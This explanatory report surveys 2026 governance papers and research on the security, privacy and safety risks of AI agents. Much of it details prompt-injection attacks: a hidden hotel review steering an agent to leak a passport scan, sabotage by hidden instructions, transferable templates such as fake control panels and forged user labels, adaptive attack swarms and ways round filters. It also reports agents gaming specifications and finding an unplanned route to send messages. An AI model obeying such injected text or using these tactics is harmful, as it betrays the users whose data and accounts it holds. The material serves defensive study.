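# Privacy, security and safety risks of AI agents, and the controls that governance reports propose

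## What an AI agent is and why acting changes the risks

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software, with limited human direction. People use agents to write and repair programs, handle customer complaints, gather research and book travel. These tasks take many steps, and often nobody approves each one. A chatbot may run on the same model, but it only returns text or images, and a person then decides whether to use them. An agent can send an email or spend money itself, so its errors, and outsiders' attempts to trick it, can do damage before anyone has reviewed its actions. Governments, regulators and security agencies published a good deal about these risks in 2026. Their publications differ on how much of the danger is new, and on whether they recommend measures that a reader could put into practice.

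### The parts of an agent and how they work together

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes in its January 2026 report on agentic AI as a statistical model trained on vast amounts of language. On its own, the model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or remember yesterday's conversation. The software around the model, called the harness or, by some authors, scaffolding, supplies those abilities. The harness gives the model tools, which are any programs, services or data sources it can call, such as a mailbox, web browser, database or payment system. It also keeps the agent's memory, the information the agent stores and reuses within one task or across many. The model does most of the planning, which means splitting a goal into steps, by writing the steps out as text, though a developer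 can set some of them in advance.

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant, "Book me a flight to the Lisbon conference for under £300. The dates are in my email." The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any useful notes from memory (such as the user's preference for aisle seats) and the user's message into one long text for the model. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for "Lisbon". It can't search the mailbox itself, so the harness runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the text. The model processes the longer text, identifies the dates and outputs a request for a web search for flights. The harness returns the contents of several web pages. The model compares fares, selects one and outputs a request for the harness to pay.

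The next step depends on the settings. The ICO mentions agents that can make purchases up to a set limit but must ask permission to spend more. If the fare is within the limit, the harness pays, the model writes a confirmation, and the agent saves a note in memory that the user flies from Gatwick for next time. The agent keeps reading, deciding and acting until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops the process.

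No programmer wrote down the order of those steps. If the mailbox had held two Lisbon conferences, the assistant might have asked the user which one, searched the calendar, or guessed. Everything the assistant reads is added to the same text as the user's request, including email from strangers and web pages written by airlines or fraudsters. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply by the AI company Perplexity to questions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares such text to program code because it steers which tool the model calls next. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

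The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the first level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting under permissions that the user has delegated, and logs what it did. At the fourth, it monitors changes in people's availability and reschedules within set limits. Similarly, a travel assistant would list flights at the first level and rebook a cancelled flight overnight at the fourth. The same model could serve at all four levels, because the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, can largely determine the level through the harness and the permissions.

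### Three official definitions and three hard cases

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) describes an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the document jointly. They list the system's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They say agentic systems differ from earlier language model systems because they accomplish goals that nobody has fully specified, act autonomously, direct their behaviour towards a goal and make long-term plans.

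The ICO notes that in computing, "agent" has long meant any software that carries out tasks with some degree of automation, such as a program that reorders stock. It uses "agentic AI" for the systems developers create when they connect a language model, or a similar general-purpose model, to tools, databases, memory and ways of affecting the world. The ICO expects these systems to be able, to some extent, to perceive information (including messy material not written for machines), plan, act, and learn with memory.

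NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), to which Perplexity replied, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software whose tools allow "a range of discretionary actions". It limits its questions to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The definitions used by the ICO and the six agencies do not require a lasting effect on the world.

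A chatbot that runs a web search to answer a question about tomorrow's weather in Lisbon shows how these definitions differ. It falls outside NIST's scope because the search is not meant to change anything, and NIST excludes chatbots and retrieval systems (which look up documents before answering) unless someone has arranged for them to act autonomously. The ICO excludes only chatbots without external tools. Web search is an external tool, so whether this chatbot counts as an agent depends on how far it pursues goals by itself. The agencies' description suggests it does not count, since one question and one search involve no long-term plan. NIST's test is the clearest of the three, but it also leaves the largest gap, because a web request sends information out even when it changes nothing. Li and colleagues describe a poisoned web page that instructs a browsing agent to read the user's calendar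 and send the entries to an attacker's server, which exposes the data without altering the calendar.

Suppose a fixed script sends each new support email to a model every night, gets back the label "refund" or "no refund", and pays accordingly. It moves money without human involvement, yet none of the three definitions clearly covers it. A choice between two labels is hardly a range of discretionary actions. The ICO excludes narrow, task-specific agents that cannot learn and implement new approaches, and the script has no loosely specified goal of the sort the agencies have in mind. Perplexity's researchers similarly distinguish a workflow that a developer programmed from one that an agent constructs while it runs. This distinction is sensible as a definition but would be a poor guide to what is safe, because a customer who writes "label this message refund" in an email may well get the money.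 The script is easier to secure only because an auditor can list the two things it can do and cap the payments.

All three definitions cover a coding agent that starts sub-agents, which are other agents that do parts of the job, but it is hard to decide what to count in this case. NIST treats the sub-agents and the software that coordinates them as one system, and the six agencies note that some systems create sub-agents autonomously. The person who approved the task may therefore not know how many agents are working on it. To address this, the Government of Canada says departments should designate an owner for each agent, who is also responsible for any sub-agents the agent uses.

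### Sorting the risks

Privacy, security and safety overlap, and official documents do not always distinguish them. Asking what is harmed and whether anyone is attacking helps to tell them apart.

A security risk is the chance that an attacker gets an agent to breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. Li and colleagues explain what these three standard terms mean for agents. Confidentiality fails when sensitive information leaks to people who have no right to it. Integrity fails when someone or something alters data, decisions or actions in an unauthorised or misleading way. Their examples include deleted files and an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. Availability fails when the agent exhausts its resources, stalls or gets stuck in a loop.

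A privacy risk is the chance that someone collects, infers, uses or discloses personal information in ways that the person it describes would not reasonably expect. This can happen without an attacker. A safety risk is the chance that an agent's own behaviour, without an attack, injures people, destroys property or loses its user's money. The travel assistant can produce all three kinds of failure. If a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page gets it to send the user's passport number to a thief, that is a security failure that harms privacy. If it enters the passport number in an optional box on an honest hotel's form, that harms privacy without any attack. If it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, that is a safety failure in the broad sense.

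NIST uses "security" more broadly, to include cases where nobody has tampered with the model but its behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and is another respondent to NIST, argues that even this broader definition leaves out some harms. In one of its examples, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read all of these documents, so there is no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, but the employees still suffer a privacy harm.

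Risks also differ in how much they result from using an agent. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's report on agentic AI, separates problems that agents share with other AI from those they make worse and those they introduce. The same categories work for security and safety risks.

Agents inherit the risk of hallucination from language models, which sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. A travel assistant that misstates an airline's baggage rules makes the same error a chatbot would. Prompt injection, however, becomes more harmful when a system can act. According to Anthropic, manipulation that would get a bad answer from a chatbot gets a bad action from an agent. A user could lose the money in an account rather than just read a misleading paragraph.

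Anthropic gives memory poisoning as an example of a threat that is closer to new. An agent routinely saves information for later use, such as preferences, summaries and methods that worked. It may save a mistaken inference, or an attacker may plant false content in a document that the agent will summarise. The agent may then act on the falsehood weeks later, long after it passed the filters that inspect incoming material, and the action looks like ordinary reasoning from trusted notes. Some chatbots also have memory, so the novelty lies more in acting on a stored falsehood than in storing it. Anthropic drew this threat from its own research and from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and had no observed incidents to report.

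Researchers may classify the same risk differently, usually because they compare agents with different things. Anthropic calls prompt injection an amplified threat because it existed before agents did. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks, holds that indirect prompt injection has no counterpart in conventional security. Li and colleagues say that computer security has always struggled to keep data from running as code, and that language model agents are the latest and perhaps the most severe instance of this problem. Prompt injection is therefore an old risk with higher stakes if agents are compared with chatbots, but either a new risk or an unusually bad case of a familiar one if they are compared with conventional software, such as a payroll program.

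### The argument that acting makes a difference in kind

Mallah states the strong position outright. The move from generating content to taking consequential action is, in his words, "categorical, not incremental". Set out in full, and with help from Perplexity's researchers, the argument runs like this:

1. A passive model's output does nothing until a person uses it. An agent's output is already an action, so the person who might have caught the error is no longer in the way.
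2. An agent assembles its own sequence of steps while it runs. Nobody can list beforehand everything it might do, which makes it hard to rule out the harmful possibilities or to prove the system safe.
3. Text that the agent reads can redirect it. An attacker needs no flaw in the code, and for an agent that browses the web the places from which an attack could come include, in principle, the entire internet.
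4. To be useful, an agent needs wide access to files, accounts and the credentials that open them. Whoever controls the agent has all of it.
5. Existing safeguards rest on assumptions that agents break. Desktop security gives human users enough power to do real mischief, on the reasoning that most of them act in good faith, that audits and punishment deter many of the rest, and that people work slowly. Conventional software behaves predictably within a narrow task. An agent has the powers of the user and the speed of the machine, and its behaviour is not predictable.

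If all of this is true, an organisation can fully follow its current security rules and still suffer harms that those rules do not address.

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take the opposing view that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The guidance therefore advises organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks and to apply the established methods of designing for security from the start, layering defences, controlling identities and access, monitoring continuously and planning for incidents.

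This weakens parts of the argument. Software acted without human sign-off long before language models, and the ICO's stock-ordering program spends money too. The lack of human sign-off therefore cannot be the whole difference. More of it lies in the agent's open-ended choice of steps and in the text that can redirect that choice. Wide access is also partly a choice. Mallah calls it a basic design failure that agents commonly hold broad credentials that never expire. Better design can avoid this, and he recommends least privilege, an established security rule that gives a program only the access its task needs.

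Cases in which nobody breaks a rule are harder to dismiss. Anthropic describes an agent without access to email that finds it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had given it access to the calendar. US federal law, as Anthropic reads it, centres the definition of a security incident on events that occur "without lawful authority", and NIST's handbook on incident response gives seven examples, each of which begins with an attacker. The calendar case fits neither the definition nor the examples. Security departments have always dealt with employees who have valid access and do the wrong thing, but they manage them with training, contracts and the prospect of dismissal. The six agencies concede that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents.

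The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The agencies conclude that the risks of agents extend beyond those of traditional software and of generative AI. Mallah, in the other camp, accepts that least privilege, layered defences and zero trust (checking every request, wherever it comes from) still apply to agents. He wants NIST to extend its frameworks to fill three gaps. The frameworks assume a bounded set of entry points and predictable behaviour. They do not specify whose instructions take priority when those of the user, developer, platform and sub-agent conflict. They also do not address interactions among many agents, where each agent may pass its own inspection while the group does harm.

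*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of more than 80 substantive filings to NIST, found that the most common position by far was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position. It was the most common even though the filings treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Both papers summarise the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, many of which sell agents or products to secure them. Tests and incident data are needed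 to show whether the adapted principles work.

### Concrete controls and binding rules

Adapting a principle takes more than restating it. From here on, a recommendation counts as a concrete control if it specifies who must act, what exactly they must do, in which cases, and how someone could check that they did it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise vendors and operators to upskill the organisation and build AI literacy. This advice names only the organisation as the actor, and it doesn't specify an action, which staff or agents it concerns, or how to check that it has been followed. A firm could respond with a lunchtime talk or a year of courses, and no inspector could show that either fell short. Other advice in the document is more specific, such as telling operators to hold any request to delete logs until a human approves it.

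The Government of Canada's guide recommends that federal employees and departments that design or deploy an agent include a step where a person reviews and confirms any action that changes the state of a system. The guide describes these actions as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. The only exception is for actions whose expected impact is demonstrably low and which are trivially easy to reverse. Under this rule, the travel assistant could search the mailbox and the web freely but would need a person's confirmation before making a payment. The guide also recommends that they log the agent's actions and the approvals given in a system the agent cannot change, so an auditor can check the log for payments without a recorded approval. However, "demonstrably" leaves room for interpretation, because the guide does not specify how low an impact must be or who decides.

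A control can pass this test and still be ineffective. For example, an employee who approves every payment without reading it would leave a complete log.

The Canadian recommendation is precise, but it is guidance and so not compulsory. The guide refers departments to a separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making and to their other legal obligations. UK data protection law is binding but often less specific. Article 5(1)(c) of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection statute, requires personal information to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. An organisation that runs a travel assistant on personal data must comply, but the article does not specify how many months of email the assistant may search. Other binding rules are fairly specific. The ICO explains that if an organisation judges that an agent will pose a high risk to people's information,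 it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks and how to reduce them. This duty sets out who must do what, and when, and a regulator can ask to see the assessment.

A recommendation's force depends largely on the kind of document that contains it. An advisory report comes from a body that offers expertise to governments or the public. It describes risks and may recommend responses, but nobody has to follow it. In a regulator's survey, an authority with legal powers explores a technology before deciding how to use those powers. The ICO's report listing eight novel data protection risks of agents is one such survey, and the regulator states that it is "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". In guidance, an organisation tells a particular audience what to do, as the six agencies and the Canadian government do, though guidance usually carries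 no penalty of its own. A standard is an agreed specification that organisations can adopt and that auditors can test them against. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST produces voluntary guidelines meant to inform industry-led standards. Law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it.

These categories overlap. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. Once NIST publishes a standard for agents, they expect courts to treat it as the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, federal purchasers to write it into contracts, and insurers to ask about it before they offer cover. They cite no case of this happening with agents so far. Their clearest example is identity, where several companies each want NIST to build on their own method for giving every agent a verifiable identity. Whichever design NIST chooses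 would become the default that every other firm has to build against, even though no law requires it.

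## Hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can sometimes misuse someone else's agent without breaking into it, by putting instructions in something the agent will read. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking when it leads the agent to take harmful actions. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to get past the model's safeguards.

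### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Older software had a similar flaw. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a command and the database may run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A harness gives a language model a single text with no such separation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems, traces agent hijacking to this lack of separation.

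A harness can put labels around an email to mark where it begins and ends, and training can make the model more likely to treat the labelled text as information rather than instructions. But the labels are also text, so an attacker can write fake ones.

Having the model ignore every instruction outside the user's message would not help either. A user who says "The dates are in my email" wants the assistant to act on what it finds there. If the conference organisers ask delegates to register before they book a room, a good assistant would at least mention it. A coding agent often has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, which the model often can't tell from the text alone.

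### How an injection leaks a document

Suppose the travel assistant can read the user's mailbox and cloud drive, browse the web and fill in forms. The user asks it to find a hotel near the Lisbon conference. An attacker has posted a review on a real hotel's page that includes a passage people would overlook, perhaps because it is white text on a white background. The passage is written for AI agents and presents an identity check as part of booking.

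The model requests the page, and the harness adds the page's full text, including the passage, to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to search the drive for a passport scan, and the harness runs the search because the user gave the assistant access to the drive. Next, the model outputs a request to submit the scan to a web address from the passage, and the harness submits the scan. The model then returns to the original task and lists three good hotels.

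Nothing malfunctioned, and the assistant used only permissions the user had granted. The user sees a list of hotels and has no reason to be suspicious. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, treat this concealment as a separate danger and point out that users tend to look only at the final answer. Most agents also show a record of their tool calls, but it is usually too long and complicated for a person to check.

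A chatbot without tools would do less damage with the same page. If the user pasted it in, the hidden passage might change the ranking of the hotels or lead the chatbot to recommend uploading a passport somewhere. The user would still have to take that advice, and the chatbot would have no passport scan to leak. A model without tools can still do harm through the people who rely on it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), mentions researchers who hid instructions in their papers so that language models would review them favourably. An editor who relied on such a review might accept a bad paper, but would at least have had the chance to read it first.

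### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

By a popular rule of thumb, an agent is most dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The passport theft needed all three elements. NIST's January 2026 request for information groups similar items, mentioning network access permissions and the management of sensitive and untrusted data as possible oversight controls.

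If the assistant cannot open the mailbox or the drive, the attacker cannot use the hidden passage to make it send the passport scan. The attacker could still steal whatever the user typed into the request and make the assistant book the wrong hotel on the user's card.

If the assistant reads no untrusted content, an attacker has nowhere to put the instruction. In theory this is the most thorough remedy, but it is also the hardest to apply, because the mailbox accepts messages from anyone and hotel pages carry reviews by strangers. A firm could limit the assistant to price feeds from a few airlines, but that would make it much less useful, and someone could still tamper with a feed.

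With no way to send data out, the assistant might find the passport scan but could not deliver it. However, blocking every channel is difficult. Even with email blocked, an agent can leak text by putting it in the address of a web page it requests or in the comment box of a booking form.

An attacker can sabotage an agent's task without extracting any information. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues designed, a marketing email carries a hidden instruction telling the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. In another kind of attack, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

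The rule of thumb therefore describes theft well, and removing any one element would stop most theft. But an agent can be used for sabotage if it reads untrusted content and has the power to change something important. Cutting off an agent's network access does a lot to keep the user's files secret, but a hijacked agent could still delete them.

### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a three-week public competition in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis methods. The primary account is a paper by Dziemian and colleagues, some of whom work for developers whose models were in the competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate, earlier competition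 that involved 22 models and 1.8 million attacks.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as shopping or medical software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with a gap in an email, file or web page for the competitor's text. Competitors could read the conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply to the user hid the action.

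The 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation was not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing models this way when choosing one for an agent, since capability is a poor guide to security.

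Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would rarely see the conversation or know the names of the agent's tools. But the percentages also count every trial run as an attempt, including those that competitors never submitted for judging. About 13% of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is higher still, at 13 of the 37 in the main rounds for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

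After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a strong model and expect it to work on many weaker ones. One template, which presents the exchange as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes in wording. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions in general, which would explain why the same attacks work on models from different companies.

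Newer models resist these particular attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI showed this in January 2025 with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. In the office tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then wrote attacks for this model, using some of the tasks to develop them and the rest to measure them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

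The same thing happened with much stronger models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. When the attack text stayed fixed, it succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When an attacker could revise it up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

Kurakin and colleagues automated the attacker as well. Their system runs 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of the best attacks so far. It tries up to 320 versions of an attack in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted the attacks in 66 scenarios.

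Three of the other models also appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection tested 11 models against one fixed message that impersonates the user. The table gives the results on the larger of its two test sets.

| Model | Success rate of one fixed attack (Reflection) | Scenarios in which the adaptive attacker succeeded (Kurakin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
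| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |

The tests also differ in how harmful the requested actions were. Reflection's attack tried to make the agent do something plainly harmful, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the agent books a tutoring session, because they wanted to know whether the model follows a stray instruction at all. A model that logs the reading might still refuse to forward the code. The *BrowseSafe++* results are consistent with this. Against Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded 41% of the time, but those that aimed to change something in an application succeeded only 8% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues still have a reason to worry about harmless actions, because an attacker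 can chain them. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they make a ransomware attack.

They also switched off Google's defences around its models. A smaller test kept those defences on, but used an older model and allowed only 25 tries per scenario. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. That is a much better result for the defender, but the attacker was also much less persistent.

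Developers have reported even lower rates for complete products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against its Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low failure rate. If attacks worked in 2% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successes about 7% of the time. Most agents are less well protected. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of many models, including some old ones, attackers hijacked an average of 19.6% of attacked runs.

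### Why a low success rate does not protect

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, it is about 39%. Even at 0.1%, an attacker can send a thousand emails for very little money and have a 63% chance of at least one success.

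Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, it would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as a screen-operating agent rise from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, while the formula predicts near certainty. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

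The gap arises because an average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across ten scenarios. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, an attacker with 100 tries at each will break about six of the ten. If it is 10% in one scenario and zero in the other nine, the attacker will almost certainly break that one and none of the others. A low average therefore does not protect an operator whose agent resembles the weak scenario.

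In CAISI's 2025 test, five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, which rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The average included both sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, which had a high success rate and could give the attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI therefore advises testers to report each type of attack separately.

All of these calculations assume an attacker who does not learn from failure. One who does will get better odds with each attempt.

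### How the main defences work

The easiest defence to add is a filter, a separate program that blocks incoming material that looks like an injected instruction. The filter is often a smaller language model, and adding it requires no change to the agent's own model. But attackers can keep rewording a passage until the filter lets it through. A strict filter also blocks honest messages that resemble injections, such as the organisers' request to register before booking. Kurakin and colleagues report that a team led by Milad Nasr got past twelve published defences in 2025 by adapting its attacks, which raised success rates from almost nothing to over 90%.

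Developers can also train the model itself by showing it many examples of injected text and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Some train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the attacks get harder as the defence improves. Dziemian and colleagues found that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, which suggests that such training helps. It makes hijacking less likely but still possible. Competitors also hijacked SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection.

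More capable models also make more effective attackers. Three weaker Gemini models, given 150 tries per scenario, never broke Gemini 4 Argon's defences. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, it broke its own defences in 13% of the scenarios.

A third defence ranks instructions by their source. Developers come first, then users, and text that a tool returns has no authority. A developer can train the model to follow this ranking or state it in the model's instructions. Reflection added a short policy to its harness's standing instructions, saying that only the user's request counts as a source of intent and that tool results count as data. For Reflection's own model, Beam, the fixed attack's success rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one test set and from 3.6% to zero on the other, with little effect on ordinary work. The policy protected OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B less fully,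 as 11.6% of attacks on the second set still succeeded, down from 38.6%.

Reflection states that it did not test attackers who adapt to the policy, which they might do in at least two ways. They can forge a higher rank by making their text look like a message from the user or developer. Fake messages and labels of this kind were among the tricks that transferred best between models in the competition. Attackers can also use an exception the policy has to make, which allows tool results to supply values for the next step because an agent must be able to take a flight number or file name from them. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was especially good at making the action it wanted look like a step the user's task required.

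These three defences all depend on a model judging a piece of text correctly. Designs that separate trusted from untrusted data try to avoid that dependence. Kurakin and colleagues cite two examples, CaMeL and FIDES. In a general version of this design for the travel assistant, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan, which is to find the dates in the mailbox, compare hotels and present a list. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and it can return only the items that the plan calls for, such as a date or a price. The harness tracks where each item came from and applies fixed rules to it, such as never sending private documents to an address that came from a web page. The hidden passage in the hotel review could still mislead the second model, but that model cannot open the drive, and the plan has no step that sends a passport anywhere.

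This protects much better against the theft, but it leaves other gaps. The attacker can still corrupt the items, so the assistant may report a false price or put a bad hotel at the top of the list. Someone also has to write the rules, and a mistake in them makes the theft possible again. The biggest drawback is the loss of flexibility. If the user says "Do whatever the organisers' email asks", nobody can write the plan before reading the email, so the agent has to either refuse or let untrusted text shape its actions again.

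No single defence is enough, and the researchers who run the attacks recommend combining several. Dziemian and colleagues want designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted material from influencing which steps it takes. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Google describes such a layered strategy for the Gemini assistant in its office software. Many operators also require a person to approve risky actions, which helps only if that person can recognise a harmful one.

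### What NIST asked, and what has followed

NIST published a request for information, prepared by CAISI, on 8 January 2026 and invited replies until 9 March. The request cites CAISI's hijacking tests as evidence that the danger is real. The first of its five groups of questions covers threats specific to agents and how they vary with the model, the harness and the tools. The second covers defences, which NIST divides into controls on the model (such as training against injection), controls on the surrounding system (such as limits on data and tools), and human oversight. NIST asks how mature each method is in research and in practice.

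The remaining groups of questions are more practical. NIST asks how to assess the security of a particular agent and how to detect incidents once the agent is in use. It asks how operators can confine an agent to part of a computer system, monitor it there and undo unwanted actions. It also asks which research and government help are most urgent, and whether any established security practices are unsuitable for agents.

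NIST's announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, says the replies will inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own evaluations. The direct result so far is the summary analysis by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, which reports respondents' views but gives operators no instructions. Any guidelines will probably come through NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative.

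A guideline on prompt injection would have to describe the attacker for anyone to check compliance. If it required operators to use only models that resist 99% of attacks, Kimi K3 would pass if tested with Reflection's fixed message but fail badly if tested with Google DeepMind's swarm. The guideline would need to specify whether the attacker may adapt, how many tries it gets, which actions count as harmful and whether the product's other defences are switched on.

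## Permissions, identities and misused authority

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has made a mistake. Organisations have set permissions for employees and ordinary programs for decades, but setting them for agents is harder, partly because agents act on someone else's behalf.

### How a computer system decides who may do what

When an employee opens a payroll file, they first identify themselves to the system, usually with a username. The system then authenticates them by checking that identity with a password or a fingerprint. Finally, it authorises or refuses the request under a set of rules, which might let payroll staff read the file but only their manager change it. Programs go through the same steps, but instead of a password they present a key or a token, a string of characters that another program issued to them.

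Suppose Maria, a purchasing clerk, asks an agent to reorder printer paper. If the agent logs in to the finance system with Maria's password, the system records its actions as hers, so if the agent orders a thousand boxes, the log will show that Maria ordered them. If the agent has its own account, the log will show that an agent placed the order, but perhaps not for whom. That account probably also has more rights than Maria's, because the agent serves the whole office.

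NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. Many also run an agent on their own computer under their account, so it can do anything they can.

Administrators also struggle to predict what access an agent will need. They can look up which files a payroll program uses, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs. They therefore have to guess, and they get fewer complaints if they grant more access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists how to predict an agent's access needs among its open questions. The concept paper comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products.

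### Too much authority, borrowed authority and stolen identity

Under least privilege, a program should also lose its access once the task no longer needs it. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate describe two agents that violate this principle: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

An agent can also start with the right permissions and gradually gain too many, a problem called privilege creep. For example, an IT department might give an agent access to the contract archive for one project and forget to revoke it afterwards. The agent could then still read documents unrelated to its current work.

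A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its permissions because someone with fewer permissions tricked it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do but the employee does not.

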